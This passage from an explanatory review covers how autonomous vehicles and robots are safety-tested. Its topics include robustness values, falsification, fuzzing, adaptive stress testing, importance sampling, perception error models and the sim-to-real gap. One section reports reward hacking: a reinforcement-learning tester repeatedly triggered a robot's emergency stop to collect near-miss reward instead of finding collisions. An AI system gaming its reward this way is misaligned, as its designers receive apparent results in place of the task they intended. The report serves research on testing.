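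There is some evidence that physical measures help a search find failures. LESS Lab's *Verification and Validation of Robotic Systems*, a project page from the University of Virginia group behind SGSM, describes Phys-Fuzz, which generates test environments for mobile robots and takes account of the robot's size, estimated path and time to impact. In 24 hours of simple tests on a wheeled Husky robot, Phys-Fuzz found over 125% more failure-revealing inputs than random choice and about 40% more than a version without the physical measures. In seven days of more complex tests, these advantages shrank to 56.5% and 7%.

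### The robustness value

TTC works only for collisions. The *robustness value* works for any property that compares measured quantities with limits. It is positive if the run satisfied the property and negative if the run violated it, and its size shows by how much. For "the distance is always above 2 metres", the value is the smallest distance in the run minus 2. A closest approach of 2.3 metres scores 0.3, and one of 1.6 metres scores −0.4.

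A program builds the value for a longer formula from its parts:

| Formula | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| distance > 2 | distance − 2 |
| not *p* | minus the value of *p* |
| *p* and *q* | the smaller of the two values |
| *p* or *q* | the larger of the two values |
| always *p* | the smallest value of *p* during the run |
| eventually *p* | the largest value of *p* during the run |

*Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) notes that the value's sign always matches the ordinary true-or-false verdict. A search can therefore try to lower the value until it becomes negative, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes. With verdicts alone, closest approaches of 30 metres and 2.3 metres both count as passes, so the search has no basis for choosing which one to explore further.

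For this to work, a yes-or-no proposition such as SGSM's isStopped must be based on a number. For "the car eventually stops while the sign applies", the program can subtract the car's lowest speed during that time from a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 m/s, a car that slows to 1 m/s scores −0.9 and one that passes at 10 m/s scores −9.9.

When a formula combines several requirements, the choice of units affects how their margins compare. If a car is 0.5 metres inside its distance limit and 0.3 m/s inside its speed limit, the combined value is the smaller margin, 0.3, so the search will concentrate on speed. Measuring distance in centimetres would change the distance margin to 50 and leave the speed margin at 0.3, although the situation is the same. Testers usually have to scale each quantity by hand, for example by dividing it by its limit.

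The value also measures the margin to a limit rather than harm. Touching a pedestrian scores −2 under the distance rule at any impact speed. Duration doesn't affect the value either, because "always" keeps only the worst moment. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015) calls the ordinary value a "vertical margin" between a signal and a specification, and introduces averaged versions of the temporal operators to account for time.

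### What the robot can reach

Missing the parked car 80 metres away did no harm in the street scene because the parked car was out of physical reach. At 50 km/h, a car can't travel more than about 35 metres in the next two seconds, even if it accelerates, so even a 15-metre error in the parked car's position can't lead to a collision in that time.

*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) uses this idea to measure how varied a set of driving tests is. It calculates which region the vehicle can physically reach from its current position and speed, keeps the sensor readings that matter for that region, and simplifies them into a rough geometric shape. It treats tests that produce the same shapes as likely to exercise the same behaviour. A hundred drives past different distant buildings may therefore count as little more than one, while moving a bollard into the car's path increases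 the measured variety.

Hildebrandt and colleagues report a high positive correlation between this measure and the number of crashes a test set finds. Such a correlation is most convincing when the test sets are the same size, because adding tests tends to raise both numbers.

The size of the region depends on how far ahead the program looks. A car braking at 7 m/s² takes about two seconds to stop from 50 km/h, so looking only two seconds ahead leaves no time for a late detection, and a tester should probably look further. The region must also allow for what other people can do. A runner at 5 m/s can cover ten metres in two seconds and enter the car's path from well outside it. Althoff and Dolan also calculate reachable regions for the other road users. If the car's region never overlaps theirs, no collision is possible.

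An error outside the region can still matter if it lasts or if the planner reacts to it. A network that detects a stationary car 80 metres ahead on an empty road may cause hard braking, which the driver behind may not expect. Uber's car in Tempe still had room to stop when the pedestrian was about 74 metres away, and losing her track at that distance was harmful. Reachability therefore justifies giving distant errors less weight, but not deleting them.

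### Where candidate hazards come from

A search can vary only the situations someone has specified, and crash records are an obvious source of these. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, take eight test situations from a US government classification of what happens just before crashes.

These records mostly reflect the weaknesses of human drivers. According to a study that de Gelder and Op den Camp cite, approaching a slower or stationary vehicle accounts for more than a quarter of two-vehicle crashes in the US. But in their own simulations, an attentive driver crashed in only about three of every million such encounters. Much of the difference probably comes from real drivers who weren't looking. Robots don't get distracted this way, but they may make errors that no record of human crashes has a category for, such as repeatedly reclassifying a woman with a bicycle.

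*Hazard analysis* starts from the robot instead. Engineers list the situations it will meet and the dangerous things it could do in each, such as braking too late or braking unnecessarily. At this stage, Werling and colleagues include only conditions that affect the consequences of the behaviour and leave out its possible causes. For example, they leave out rain because, although it can make a late reaction more likely, they don't need it to assess what happens once the car has reacted too late. This keeps the list manageable. Engineers consider the causes later, when they test how often each behaviour occurs.

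For each pair of situation and behaviour, BMW's engineers can accept the risk, change the product, or require the system to avoid the behaviour. The traffic-jam system in the framework's example doesn't operate in rain or at construction sites, which removes whole groups of scenarios. Werling and colleagues add that no method they know of can guarantee a complete list.

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, addresses this incompleteness. It covers harm that can occur when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun. It divides scenarios into four classes:

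| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous** | Reduce the risk, then test again | Search for these and make them known |
| **Not hazardous** | Keep testing after each change | No harm results, but nobody has evidence of this yet |

"Unknown" here means missing from the developers' analysis, even if it is common knowledge. Everyone knows that people cross streets away from crosswalks, but Uber's software made no allowance for it. A search over walking speeds and crossing angles can find unknown dangerous combinations within a situation that the tester has already described. It won't produce a coach lying across a motorway unless someone has included coaches and overturned vehicles in the scenario language. To find situations that nobody has included, developers depend on recorded driving and monitoring after release. *Risk Management Core* (2023)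 proposes feeding unsafe scenarios found in operation into later rounds of risk analysis.

### Unrealistic or unavoidable scenarios

Critics of generated tests often object that a search rewarded for causing crashes will produce absurd scenarios, such as a pedestrian running at 60 km/h or a stationary car dropped two metres in front of the robot. Failures in such scenarios give engineers little to fix. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a review of 110 studies, lists realism among the field's limitations.

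Physical limits are the easiest filter to apply. LESS Lab's generator combines a physical model of a drone with a score for how stressful a path is, so it proposes only paths the drone can fly. In one example, a sharp turn makes the drone overshoot its waypoint and hit a wall. Similar limits on walking speed and braking rule out impossible behaviour by other actors, but still allow a lot of behaviour that rarely happens.

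To remove very unlikely behaviour, de Gelder and Op den Camp compare scenarios with recorded traffic. They were trying to make sense of a UN regulation that requires automated lane-keeping systems to avoid "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. They treat a scenario as foreseeable if its values fall within a range chosen so that

encounters per hour × probability of falling outside the range = ε

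In 63 hours of recorded driving, a vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or 20.6 times an hour. With ε at 0.1 per hour, the range must therefore include 99.5% of these events.

The result depends heavily on the statistical method. With ε at 0.01 per hour, smoothing all the recorded values into a distribution gives an upper limit of 5.41 m/s² for the average braking of the vehicle ahead. Fitting a curve to the hardest tenth of the braking events gives 3.36 m/s². A tester would keep a scenario with average braking of 4.5 m/s² under the first method and discard it under the second.

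An ε of 0.01 also allows the filter to discard events that happen once in 100 hours, which are far too frequent to ignore. In an illustrative calculation by Werling and colleagues, human drivers cause a severe or fatal injury about once in 6.7 million hours. De Gelder and Op den Camp agree that large-scale use may need a much lower threshold, and estimate that a threshold of ε requires roughly 1/ε hours of data. Their recordings cover one route, by day and in good weather, so they contain no data on pedestrians at night.

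Weighting scenarios by likelihood is safer than deleting the unlikely ones, because rare failures get little weight but the tester still knows about them. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) does this by assigning a probability to each specific scenario and comparing the total rate of harm with a tolerable rate for each severity level.

The remaining filter checks whether the robot could have avoided a collision. *A Metric to Quantify the Hazard Avoidance Capability of Vehicles* calculates where the vehicle could go, removes every path that ends in a collision, and measures what is left. If nothing is left, no planner could have avoided the crash.

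De Gelder and Op den Camp use a human standard instead. Their simulated driver takes 0.92 seconds to react on average and brakes at no more than 6 m/s². They call a collision preventable if this driver avoids it at least half the time. For example, if the vehicle ahead brakes at 5 m/s² until it has lost 85% of its speed, the driver can usually avoid a collision when both vehicles start at 20 m/s, but not when they start at 30 m/s.

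The two standards can give very different results. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, test cars at seven speeds from 20 to 50 km/h and nine initial distances from 10 to 50 metres. If a pedestrian steps out at the stated distance, a driver with the average reaction time above can't stop in time in 14 of the 63 combinations. A robot that brakes instantly at 7 m/s² fails to stop in only two. Filtering by the human standard would therefore leave out 12 combinations in which the robot could physically avoid a collision.

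Whether a crash is avoidable also depends on when the scenario starts. If a child runs out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, braking can't prevent the collision. Five seconds earlier, the car could have slowed down because the van was blocking its view. A tester should therefore try an earlier start before discarding the scenario.

A scenario with a truly unavoidable crash can still be worth keeping if tested against a different property, such as reducing impact speed. In the same example, immediate braking cuts the impact speed from 50 to about 26 km/h. Uber's software did not brake hard once a collision had become inevitable, and a tester who discarded every unavoidable scenario would have missed that fault.

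## How do test generators find high-risk scenarios?

A tester could draw scenarios at random, in the proportions in which the robot will meet them, and count the failures. This gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but it takes far too long when failures are rare. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, give the approximate relative standard error after *N* runs, where μ is the true probability of failure per run:

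relative error ≈ 1 / √(*N*μ)

If one run in 100,000 fails and the tester wants a relative error of 10%, *N* is ten million. Those runs would produce only about 100 failures. At 30 seconds per run, one simulator running in real time would need nine and a half years, and a major change to the software would make the result out of date.

Test generators save time by choosing runs that are more likely to fail. The share of failed runs therefore doesn't estimate the system's overall failure rate, and most of these methods aren't designed to estimate it.

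| Method | What guides the choice of runs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | The robustness value | A counterexample |
| Fuzzing | Random changes, often with feedback from earlier runs | Counterexamples |
| Adaptive stress testing | Failure and likelihood together | A likely counterexample |
| Importance sampling | Known probabilities, corrected afterwards | A failure probability |
| Risk-driven design | The effect of each perception error on later harm | A ranking of errors and situations |
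| Generative models | Patterns in text or recorded traffic | Candidate scenarios that someone still has to run |

### Searching for a violation

Falsification uses the robustness value, which is negative when a run violates the property. The search works like this:

1. The tester lists the scenario's open parameters and their ranges.
2. The program picks a value for each parameter and runs the simulation.
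3. A monitor calculates the robustness value of the run.
4. The program uses the values so far to choose the next settings.
5. It stops when a value is negative or the computing budget runs out.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a Berkeley toolkit that runs this loop with any simulator the tester connects to it. The toolkit searches over semantic features, such as the positions and colours of cars, and the simulator renders the images.

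*Scenic* (2020) presents a programming language, also called Scenic, in which testers can describe the scenarios. A Scenic program defines a distribution of scenes. One program in the VerifAI study recreates a crash in Tempe in March 2017, a year before the fatal one, in which a driver turning left hit a self-driving car that was going straight through a junction. Stopped traffic hid the two cars from each other. The program places each of these cars in its lane, with a stationary car between them. The stationary car is up to half a metre off the middle of its lane, and another car is five to eight metres behind it. Each sample gives a slightly different crash. Dreossi and colleagues used the samples to work out how early a "smart" junction would have to warn the self-driving car. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) explains that newer versions of Scenic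 also let the tester describe how the actors behave after the start.

VerifAI offers several ways to choose the next settings. Passive samplers ignore earlier results. One of them uses the *Halton sequence*, which fills a range more evenly than random numbers. Its base-2 values come from writing 1, 2, 3 and 4 in binary as 1, 10, 11 and 100, reversing the digits and putting them after the binary point. In decimal, this gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.125, so each new value falls in a gap left by the earlier ones.

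Active samplers use the results of earlier runs to choose new scenarios. In *Bayesian optimisation*, for example, the program fits a statistical model to the robustness values so far and tries settings where the predicted value is low or very uncertain. *A Scenario-Based Platform for Testing Autonomous Vehicle Behavior Prediction Models in Simulation* (2021) describes a VerifAI sampler that handles several properties at once and favours scenarios in which the system does badly on more than one of them.

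In one test, a simulated car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to change lanes when it came within 15 metres of them. The test generator varied the positions and orientations of all the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. This revealed that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, which made the car change lanes too late and crash.

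A person can understand this counterexample and act on it, which is rarely true of a list of altered pixels. VerifAI also collects its counterexamples in a table with one column per feature, so a tester can check whether "orange" recurs. But the search doesn't measure how often a car meets cones in front of an orange vehicle. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety, because a different algorithm or a longer search might have found a violation.

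### Testing the network and the vehicle separately

Learned perception makes falsification harder because the robustness value can change abruptly. As a scene gets darker, a car may keep stopping five metres short of an obstacle until the network misses the obstacle and the car hits it. The earlier runs all have the same robustness value, so they don't guide the search toward darker scenes.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, deal with this by searching for the network's errors separately. Their example is an emergency-braking system that approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. Radar covers the last 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a network that decides whether a camera image contains a car. The search has four stages:

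1. Simulate the system with a perfect network, and record which combinations of speed and distance are safe.
2. Repeat this with a network that is always wrong. Combinations that are safe with the perfect network but not with this one form the *region of uncertainty*, where the network's answer decides the outcome.
3. Test the real network on images from that region, without simulating the vehicle.
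4. Put the misclassified images back into the full simulation and check whether the car crashes.

The first two stages need no images and the third needs no vehicle, so each search is much smaller than a search over both. The group varied only the obstacle's sideways position, its distance and the image brightness. In a sample of 1,000 images, AlexNet, an older image classifier, often failed to recognise a car in the middle of the road but did better with cars in either lane.

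The table gives six cases that the group then ran through the full simulation. The property is that the distance to the obstacle stays above zero.

| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness value | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 | Yes |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 | Yes |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 | Yes |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 | No |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 | No |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 | No |

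In the second case, when the group moved the obstacle to one side, AlexNet recognised it and the value rose from −23.86 to 9.09. This is good evidence that the misclassification triggered the crash. Another network, Inception-v3, misclassified a car less than five metres away, but the error made no difference because the system uses radar at that range.

The network may not be the only cause of the collisions, though. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 25 mph stops in about nine metres, and the radar covers the last 30 metres. The simulated controller must either brake much more gently or depend on the camera's earlier warning. In either case, changing the controller might work better than retraining the network.

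In a second example, the group trained a network to detect cows on the road. It classified 95% of validation images correctly, but most of the misclassified images that the search found led to a collision in simulation.

### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing*, a technique from software testing, makes many random changes to a system's inputs and checks for failures. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot software testing, points out that fuzzing doesn't require an explicit specification of what the system should do. For a robot, a collision or a loss of control is often a good enough sign of failure.

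Purely random changes waste many runs on harmless situations. Phys-Fuzz, the test generator for mobile robots from the last section, avoids some of this waste by accounting for the robot's size, its path and the time to impact. RVFuzzer, which the survey also covers, changes the control parameters of robotic vehicles and uses unstable motion to guide its search. In another study, testers fed a robot false distance readings that were plausible given its position.

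*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) applies fuzzing to the perception of Apollo, Baidu's driving software. A program called SimsV repeatedly changes the obstacles in a simulated street and their paths. The simulator produces matching camera and lidar data and provides the true position of every obstacle, so SimsV can count the obstacles Apollo misses and keep changing the scenes with the most misses. The researchers then examined the most dangerous runs and found collisions.

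Pham and colleagues also tried guiding the search by *neuron coverage*, the share of the network's units that the tests have activated. They had to slow the simulator to a fifth of real time to measure it without Apollo dropping frames. Missed obstacles seem a better guide because they can lead to a collision, while an unused unit has no clear connection to safety.

Fuzzers tend to find the same fault many times. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used one to test Apollo's planner. Of 20,635 test cases, 520 ended in hazardous behaviour, which they traced by hand to 15 root causes. They patched four of these causes, and the problems that came from them disappeared. The 15 causes are a much better measure of the campaign's results than the 520 failures. Neither number gives Apollo's failure rate on the road, because the fuzzer kept returning to scenes that had already gone badly.

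### Simulated workers

Robots in factories usually repeat the same movements, so much of the danger comes from people doing something unexpected. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) searches for such behaviour around a robot arm and a mobile robot. In the simulation, a worker walks to a storage station, picks up a part, waits for the mobile robot to pass, walks back, puts the part down and waits again.

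Even this short routine allows a lot of variation. With four possible actions and six steps, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. If the worker's speed and the two coordinates of the part on the table can each take five values, the total is 4,096 × 5³ = 512,000 behaviours. Three measures make the search manageable:

- The program rejects impossible sequences, such as putting down a part before picking one up.
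- If too many sequences remain, it starts with those closest to the normal routine. It counts how many basic mistakes separate the two: adding, omitting or replacing an action, or swapping two neighbouring ones.
- It simulates the sequences at normal speed and positions, then varies these for the riskiest sequences.

The risk score is zero while the robot moves slowly, usually below 250 mm/s. Above that speed, the score rises as the worker and robot get closer. If they touch, the score is one plus the ratio of the collision force to the force permitted for that part of the body, so any fast contact scores higher than any near miss.

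Starting near the normal routine makes sense because a tired worker is more likely to skip one wait than to perform six random actions. But the number of mistakes is only a rough proxy for probability, since a shortcut that saves time may be common even if it changes three steps.

### Looking for likely failures

The worst failure that a search finds may be so improbable that it isn't worth fixing. *Adaptive stress testing* looks for likely failures instead. It uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The learner controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. A typical reward for a run is

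log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₜ − penalty

Each *p* is the probability of the disturbance at one step. The penalty is zero if the run ends in failure; otherwise it is large and grows with the distance from failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one gets the highest reward.

Suppose a car can hit a pedestrian either after a sensor fault with a probability of one in a million, or after five missed frames with a probability of 0.1 each. If the misses are independent, their joint probability is one in 100,000. Their natural logarithms add up to −11.5, compared with −13.8 for the sensor fault, so the learner should end up choosing the misses. Real misses often persist from one frame to the next, so a tester who assumes independence can rank the failures wrongly.

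In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier study that applied this method to an aircraft taxiing by camera. The study looked for sequences of image changes that together cause a failure, whereas most such work looks at one image at a time. They add that finding no failure with this method doesn't guarantee safety.

It also doesn't give the total probability of failure. The most likely crash might have a probability of one in ten million, but if 10,000 other crash sequences are equally likely, the total is about one in 1,000.

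### Where reinforcement learning misleads

A learner maximises its reward, which may differ from what the tester wants. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, saw this when they tested a mobile robot that delivers parts in a car factory. The learner steered a simulated worker and was rewarded for risk but not for likelihood, so this was not adaptive stress testing in the strict sense. The robot received the worker's true position, so the study tested its controller and safety stops but not its perception.

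At first, the learner earned a reward between 0 and 1 at each step for being close to the moving robot, and between 100 and 200 for a collision, which ended the run. It often avoided collisions and instead had the simulated worker step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, move away so that the robot would start again, and repeat this until time ran out.

Each step spent half a metre from a moving robot earns a reward of about 0.6. At 20 steps a second, this adds up to about 182 over 15 seconds, while a slow collision earns little more than 100. Staying close to collect the larger reward is *reward hacking*, in which a learner collects reward in a way that its designers didn't intend.

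Huck and colleagues fixed the problem by rewarding only the highest risk in each run, so repeated near misses no longer added to the reward. Computing time fell by 19% to 61%, depending on the setup.

With the new reward, the learner found more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons. One learner exploited a gap between the areas that the robot's laser scanners cover, a flaw that engineers can correct. But the learner found only slightly more types of collision than random movement did, 62 compared with 59. The group had defined 78 types in total, eight or nine for each of the nine setups.

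This is partly because the group had improved the random baseline by preventing the simulated worker from walking into walls. A tester who wants to find new kinds of failure should probably run such a baseline too, since it takes little work to set up and has no reward to exploit.

### Turning selected runs into a probability

With *importance sampling*, a tester can favor dangerous conditions and still estimate the real-world failure rate. Each failed run gets a weight, *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability of its conditions in reality and *q* is their probability in the test. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

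Suppose fog occurs 1% of the time, but the tester runs half of 1,000 simulations in fog. Fifty of the fog runs fail and none of the clear ones do. The raw share of failures is 5%. Each failure in fog has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the corrected rate is

50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Ordinary random testing would have produced about ten fog runs and one failure. The corrected estimate has a relative standard error of about 13%. Random testing would need roughly 56,000 runs to match that.

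However, that error assumes that the car never fails in clear weather, and 500 clear runs are weak evidence for this. Each clear run has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so one failure in clear weather would have tripled the estimate to about 0.3%. With no failures, the clear runs show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in clear weather is below about 0.6%, six times the estimated total. Importance sampling works well when the tester adds runs where the important failures occur, but it can give a low failure estimate with a small error when they occur elsewhere.

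Often nobody knows in advance where the right place is. The *cross-entropy method* learns it in stages:

1. Simulate a batch of runs.
2. Sort them by robustness value and keep the worst few per cent, even if none of them failed.
3. Adjust the sampling probabilities so that runs like these become more common.
4. Repeat until many runs fail.
5. Simulate a final batch and correct it with the weights.

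The second step matters most for rare failures. A search that learned only from failed runs couldn't start if the first batch contained none.

### Simulating the mistakes instead of the images

The search can also vary the network's mistakes directly. A *perception error model* is a statistical model that replaces a perception network and reproduces its typical mistakes without rendering sensor data. Innes and Ramamoorthy built one for YOLOv3, a detector trained on real street images from KITTI. They compared the detector's output with the labels of 37,498 obstacles, then trained a small network to predict the chance of detecting an obstacle given its type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion.

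This has two advantages over using simulated images. The mistakes come from real photographs, and each run takes about a tenth of the computation because the simulation doesn't have to render and process images.

One experiment used the model in a simulated car driving 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h. The car in front brakes suddenly. The following car brakes if it detects an obstacle within ten metres, and a gap of less than two metres counts as a crash. The cross-entropy method learned how often the detector should miss at each distance to produce likely crashes, using ten batches of 100 runs and a final batch of 100.

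| Method | Crashes in the runs used for the estimate | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detector misses half the time, 100 runs | 77 of 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detector misses half the time, 1,000 runs | 748 of 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Learned miss rates | 52 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

(The last two columns are averages over ten repetitions, with the crash counts as reported.)

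Making the detector miss half of all frames causes the most crashes but gives a useless estimate of crash probability. Many of the misses have no effect on whether the cars crash, yet they make each run extremely improbable under the real miss rates. The estimate had not converged, since it grew about 18,000-fold when the number of runs rose from 100 to 1,000. The learned version keeps the detection rate at 98% to 99.9% while the cars are far apart and lowers it only as they approach the distance where a failure to brake causes a crash.

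The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is not a reliable guide to the chance of a real crash. Its standard error is about three quarters of its value, and no one can check it by random testing. More seriously, the model draws an answer for each frame regardless of earlier misses, as the Caltech group's Markov chain does. Innes and Ramamoorthy make the same assumption in their introduction when they calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy has a probability of 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, of missing 20 frames in a row. But if one vehicle in 1,000 were of a kind that the detector never recognises, such as an unusual trailer, the crash probability would be about 0.001, or 200 billion times the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

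The paper acknowledges that the model also leaves out weather, time of day and false detections. The model predicts misses only moderately well, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The experiment is much better evidence that the search works than that the car is safe.

### Ranking errors by the harm they do

Corso and colleagues ask which perception errors would do the most harm. Their *risk function*, ρ(*s*, ε), is the expected future cost of making the error ε in the state *s*. To calculate it, they assume a rough model of the errors that perception will make later and work backwards from possible accidents. If they don't trust that model, they replace the expected cost with the average cost of the worst outcomes.

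They then give each state a weight:

*w*(*s*) = max over ε of ρ(*s*, ε) − ρ(*s*, 0)

The weight is the difference in risk between the worst possible perception error and no error. In a state where an accident is unavoidable, the risk is high but the weight is close to zero, since perfect perception wouldn't help. The weight is also small when there is plenty of time to correct a mistake. It is largest when there is just enough time to act, as in the street scene where the car had 18 metres to stop and needed 14.

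The group used the ranking to train better networks by adding the risk of each error to the training loss and generating more training images in states with high weights. They tested both changes on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft. In each of 1,000 encounters, the two aircraft would pass within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically unless one of them manoeuvred.

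Choosing the training images by weight reduced these near collisions by 33% compared with spreading them evenly. Adding the risk term brought the reduction to 37%, while the risk term alone helped only slightly. Each design had only three training runs, so it is unclear whether the risk term adds much once the images are chosen by weight.

A smaller experiment shows why the direction of an error matters. A controller has to keep a pendulum upright using camera images. If the pendulum leans slightly to one side, overestimating the lean still produces a push in the right direction, but an estimate of zero produces no push. Ordinary training penalizes both errors equally if they are the same size. With the risk term, the average time before the pendulum fell too far rose from 234 steps to 492, out of a maximum of 500.

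A tester could use the same weights to decide which situations to test first. The ranking depends on how bad each outcome is assumed to be. False alarms don't affect the risk of collision in the aircraft example, but they can in a car. The calculation also assumes that perception has no memory, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot that tracks objects over time. A team that uses one risk function to choose both its training images and its tests will neglect the same situations in both.

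### Scenarios from generative models

All these searches vary something a person has already described. Language models might help write that description, since their training text includes accident reports, traffic rules and descriptions of many strange events. Chandra Shekar and Arab cite ChatScene, a 2024 system that uses such knowledge to generate dangerous driving scenarios.

Their own system starts from a hazard analysis. A language model receives a structured description of the actors, the weather, the event that triggers the danger and the range of each parameter. It then writes Python code that sets up the scenario in the CARLA simulator. They evaluated 200 generated scenarios and report that 94.2% of the code was free of syntax errors, 91.5% matched the description and 89.3% was complete. It isn't clear exactly what they counted, because 94.2% of 200 is not a whole number.

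Code that runs but doesn't match its description is more troublesome than code with a syntax error, which stops the run. If the description calls for a child to run into the road and the generated child stays on the pavement, the car passes the test without having faced the hazard. A simple safeguard is to have the program check that the triggering event happened before it counts a pass.

Test generators can also use *diffusion models*, which turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps. Developers can train one on recorded traffic to produce new paths for cars and pedestrians, then steer it towards near misses. The movements should look more natural than those from a search that can move each actor freely. But recorded traffic contains few crashes, so the model has little training data for the situations that a tester wants.

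Neither language models nor diffusion models provide a failure probability. How often a language model suggests an overturned coach does not indicate how often one lies across a motorway. A diffusion model's output may reflect how common different movements are in its training data, but steering it towards danger changes those proportions, and the tester would need importance weights to correct for this. For now, it makes more sense to use a language model to suggest a scenario such as the overturned coach, have a person check that it is possible, and let a falsification program vary the coach's position, the light and the speed of the approaching car.

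## How are the scenarios run, and do the failures carry over to real robots?

A generated scenario must be turned into sensor data before it can be used to test a robot's perception. Testing a car against the overturned coach requires images of a coach lying on its side, but tipping one over on a motorway is impractical. The substitutes for staging a real scene differ in how much of the network's input is real.

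| Method | What the network receives | Do the robot's actions change the next input? | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered simulator | Computer graphics and simulated lidar | Yes | The simulator's records |
| Edited recording | A real image or lidar scan with a change | No | The original labels, changed to match |
| Neural reconstruction | Images generated from a recorded drive | Yes | The reconstructed map and objects |
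| Mixed reality | Live sensor data with simulated objects added | Yes | A tracking system and the simulator |
| Closed track | Live sensor data, with dummies instead of people | Yes | Satellite positioning and other instruments |

Testers usually choose rendered simulators because a crash does no damage and many copies can run at once. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the differences between simulated and real driving tests. CARLA was the most common simulator, appearing in 45 of them. But a network may react differently to rendered graphics than to photographs.

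### Editing real recordings

One way to avoid graphics is to alter real images. semSensFuzz, from LESS Lab, starts with images that people have already labelled. It makes a *semantic mutation*, a change to the things in the scene, and updates the labels to match. For example, if it pastes a car into an empty lane, it relabels the covered pixels from "road" to "car". It then runs the perception network on the new image and compares the output with the new labels.

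This gives the tester a correct answer without anyone labelling the altered image, so each test takes very little work. LESS Lab generated 150,000 altered images for five perception systems and found significant mismatches between the expected and actual outputs.

The group later did the same for lidar, with over 50,000 altered scans and five more systems. A lidar scan is a set of points in space, and a believable change has to be consistent with how the laser works. For example, a car added to the scan should block the points behind it and return fewer points at 40 metres than at ten. LESS Lab's method allows only changes that preserve realism in specified ways.

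LESS Lab describes the lidar version's false positive rate as low, but its project page doesn't give a number. Even a low rate can make a large share of the alarms false when real failures are also rare. For example, if the network fails on 2% of the scans and faulty edits cause false alarms on another 1%, a third of the alarms are false. A person should therefore inspect a random sample of the alarms before anyone retrains the network.

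Bad edits can also hide failures. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (2024) describes a program that is supposed to rotate an image but doesn't. The network gives the same answer as before, and the tester wrongly concludes that it can handle rotation. The paper also warns that edits can change more than intended, in which case the expected answer may be wrong, or leave visible seams, which rarely appear in real scenes.

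Even a perfect edit gives only an open-loop test, so the tester still needs a closed-loop test to learn which failures cause harm. LESS Lab built another test generator, DeepManeuver, partly because misleading image changes become less effective as the vehicle moves and its other components respond.

### False alarms and false confidence

The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that it can mislead testers in two ways. A *false alarm* is a failure that happens only in simulation, so engineers look for a fault the robot doesn't have. *False confidence* arises when the robot passes in simulation but would fail in the world. This is usually worse for safety, since people investigate failures much more often than passes. Testers can reduce false confidence by requiring a larger margin in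 simulation, such as three metres instead of two, but this will cause more false alarms.

*Physical AI* (2026) lists several differences between simulation and the real world besides image realism: physics, the objects and starting positions the robot meets, and what counts as success. For instance, a simulator may count a part as inserted once a robot arm has pushed it to the right depth, although it wouldn't stay there in a real fixture, and better graphics can't fix that error.

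*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) treats computing delays as a separate source of the gap between simulation and reality. It also recommends checking for a "performance flip", in which the system that does best in simulation isn't the one that does best on the track. A team that uses a simulator only to choose between two versions of its software can tolerate errors that affect both equally, but a flip would lead it to choose the worse version.

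### From the simulator to a test track

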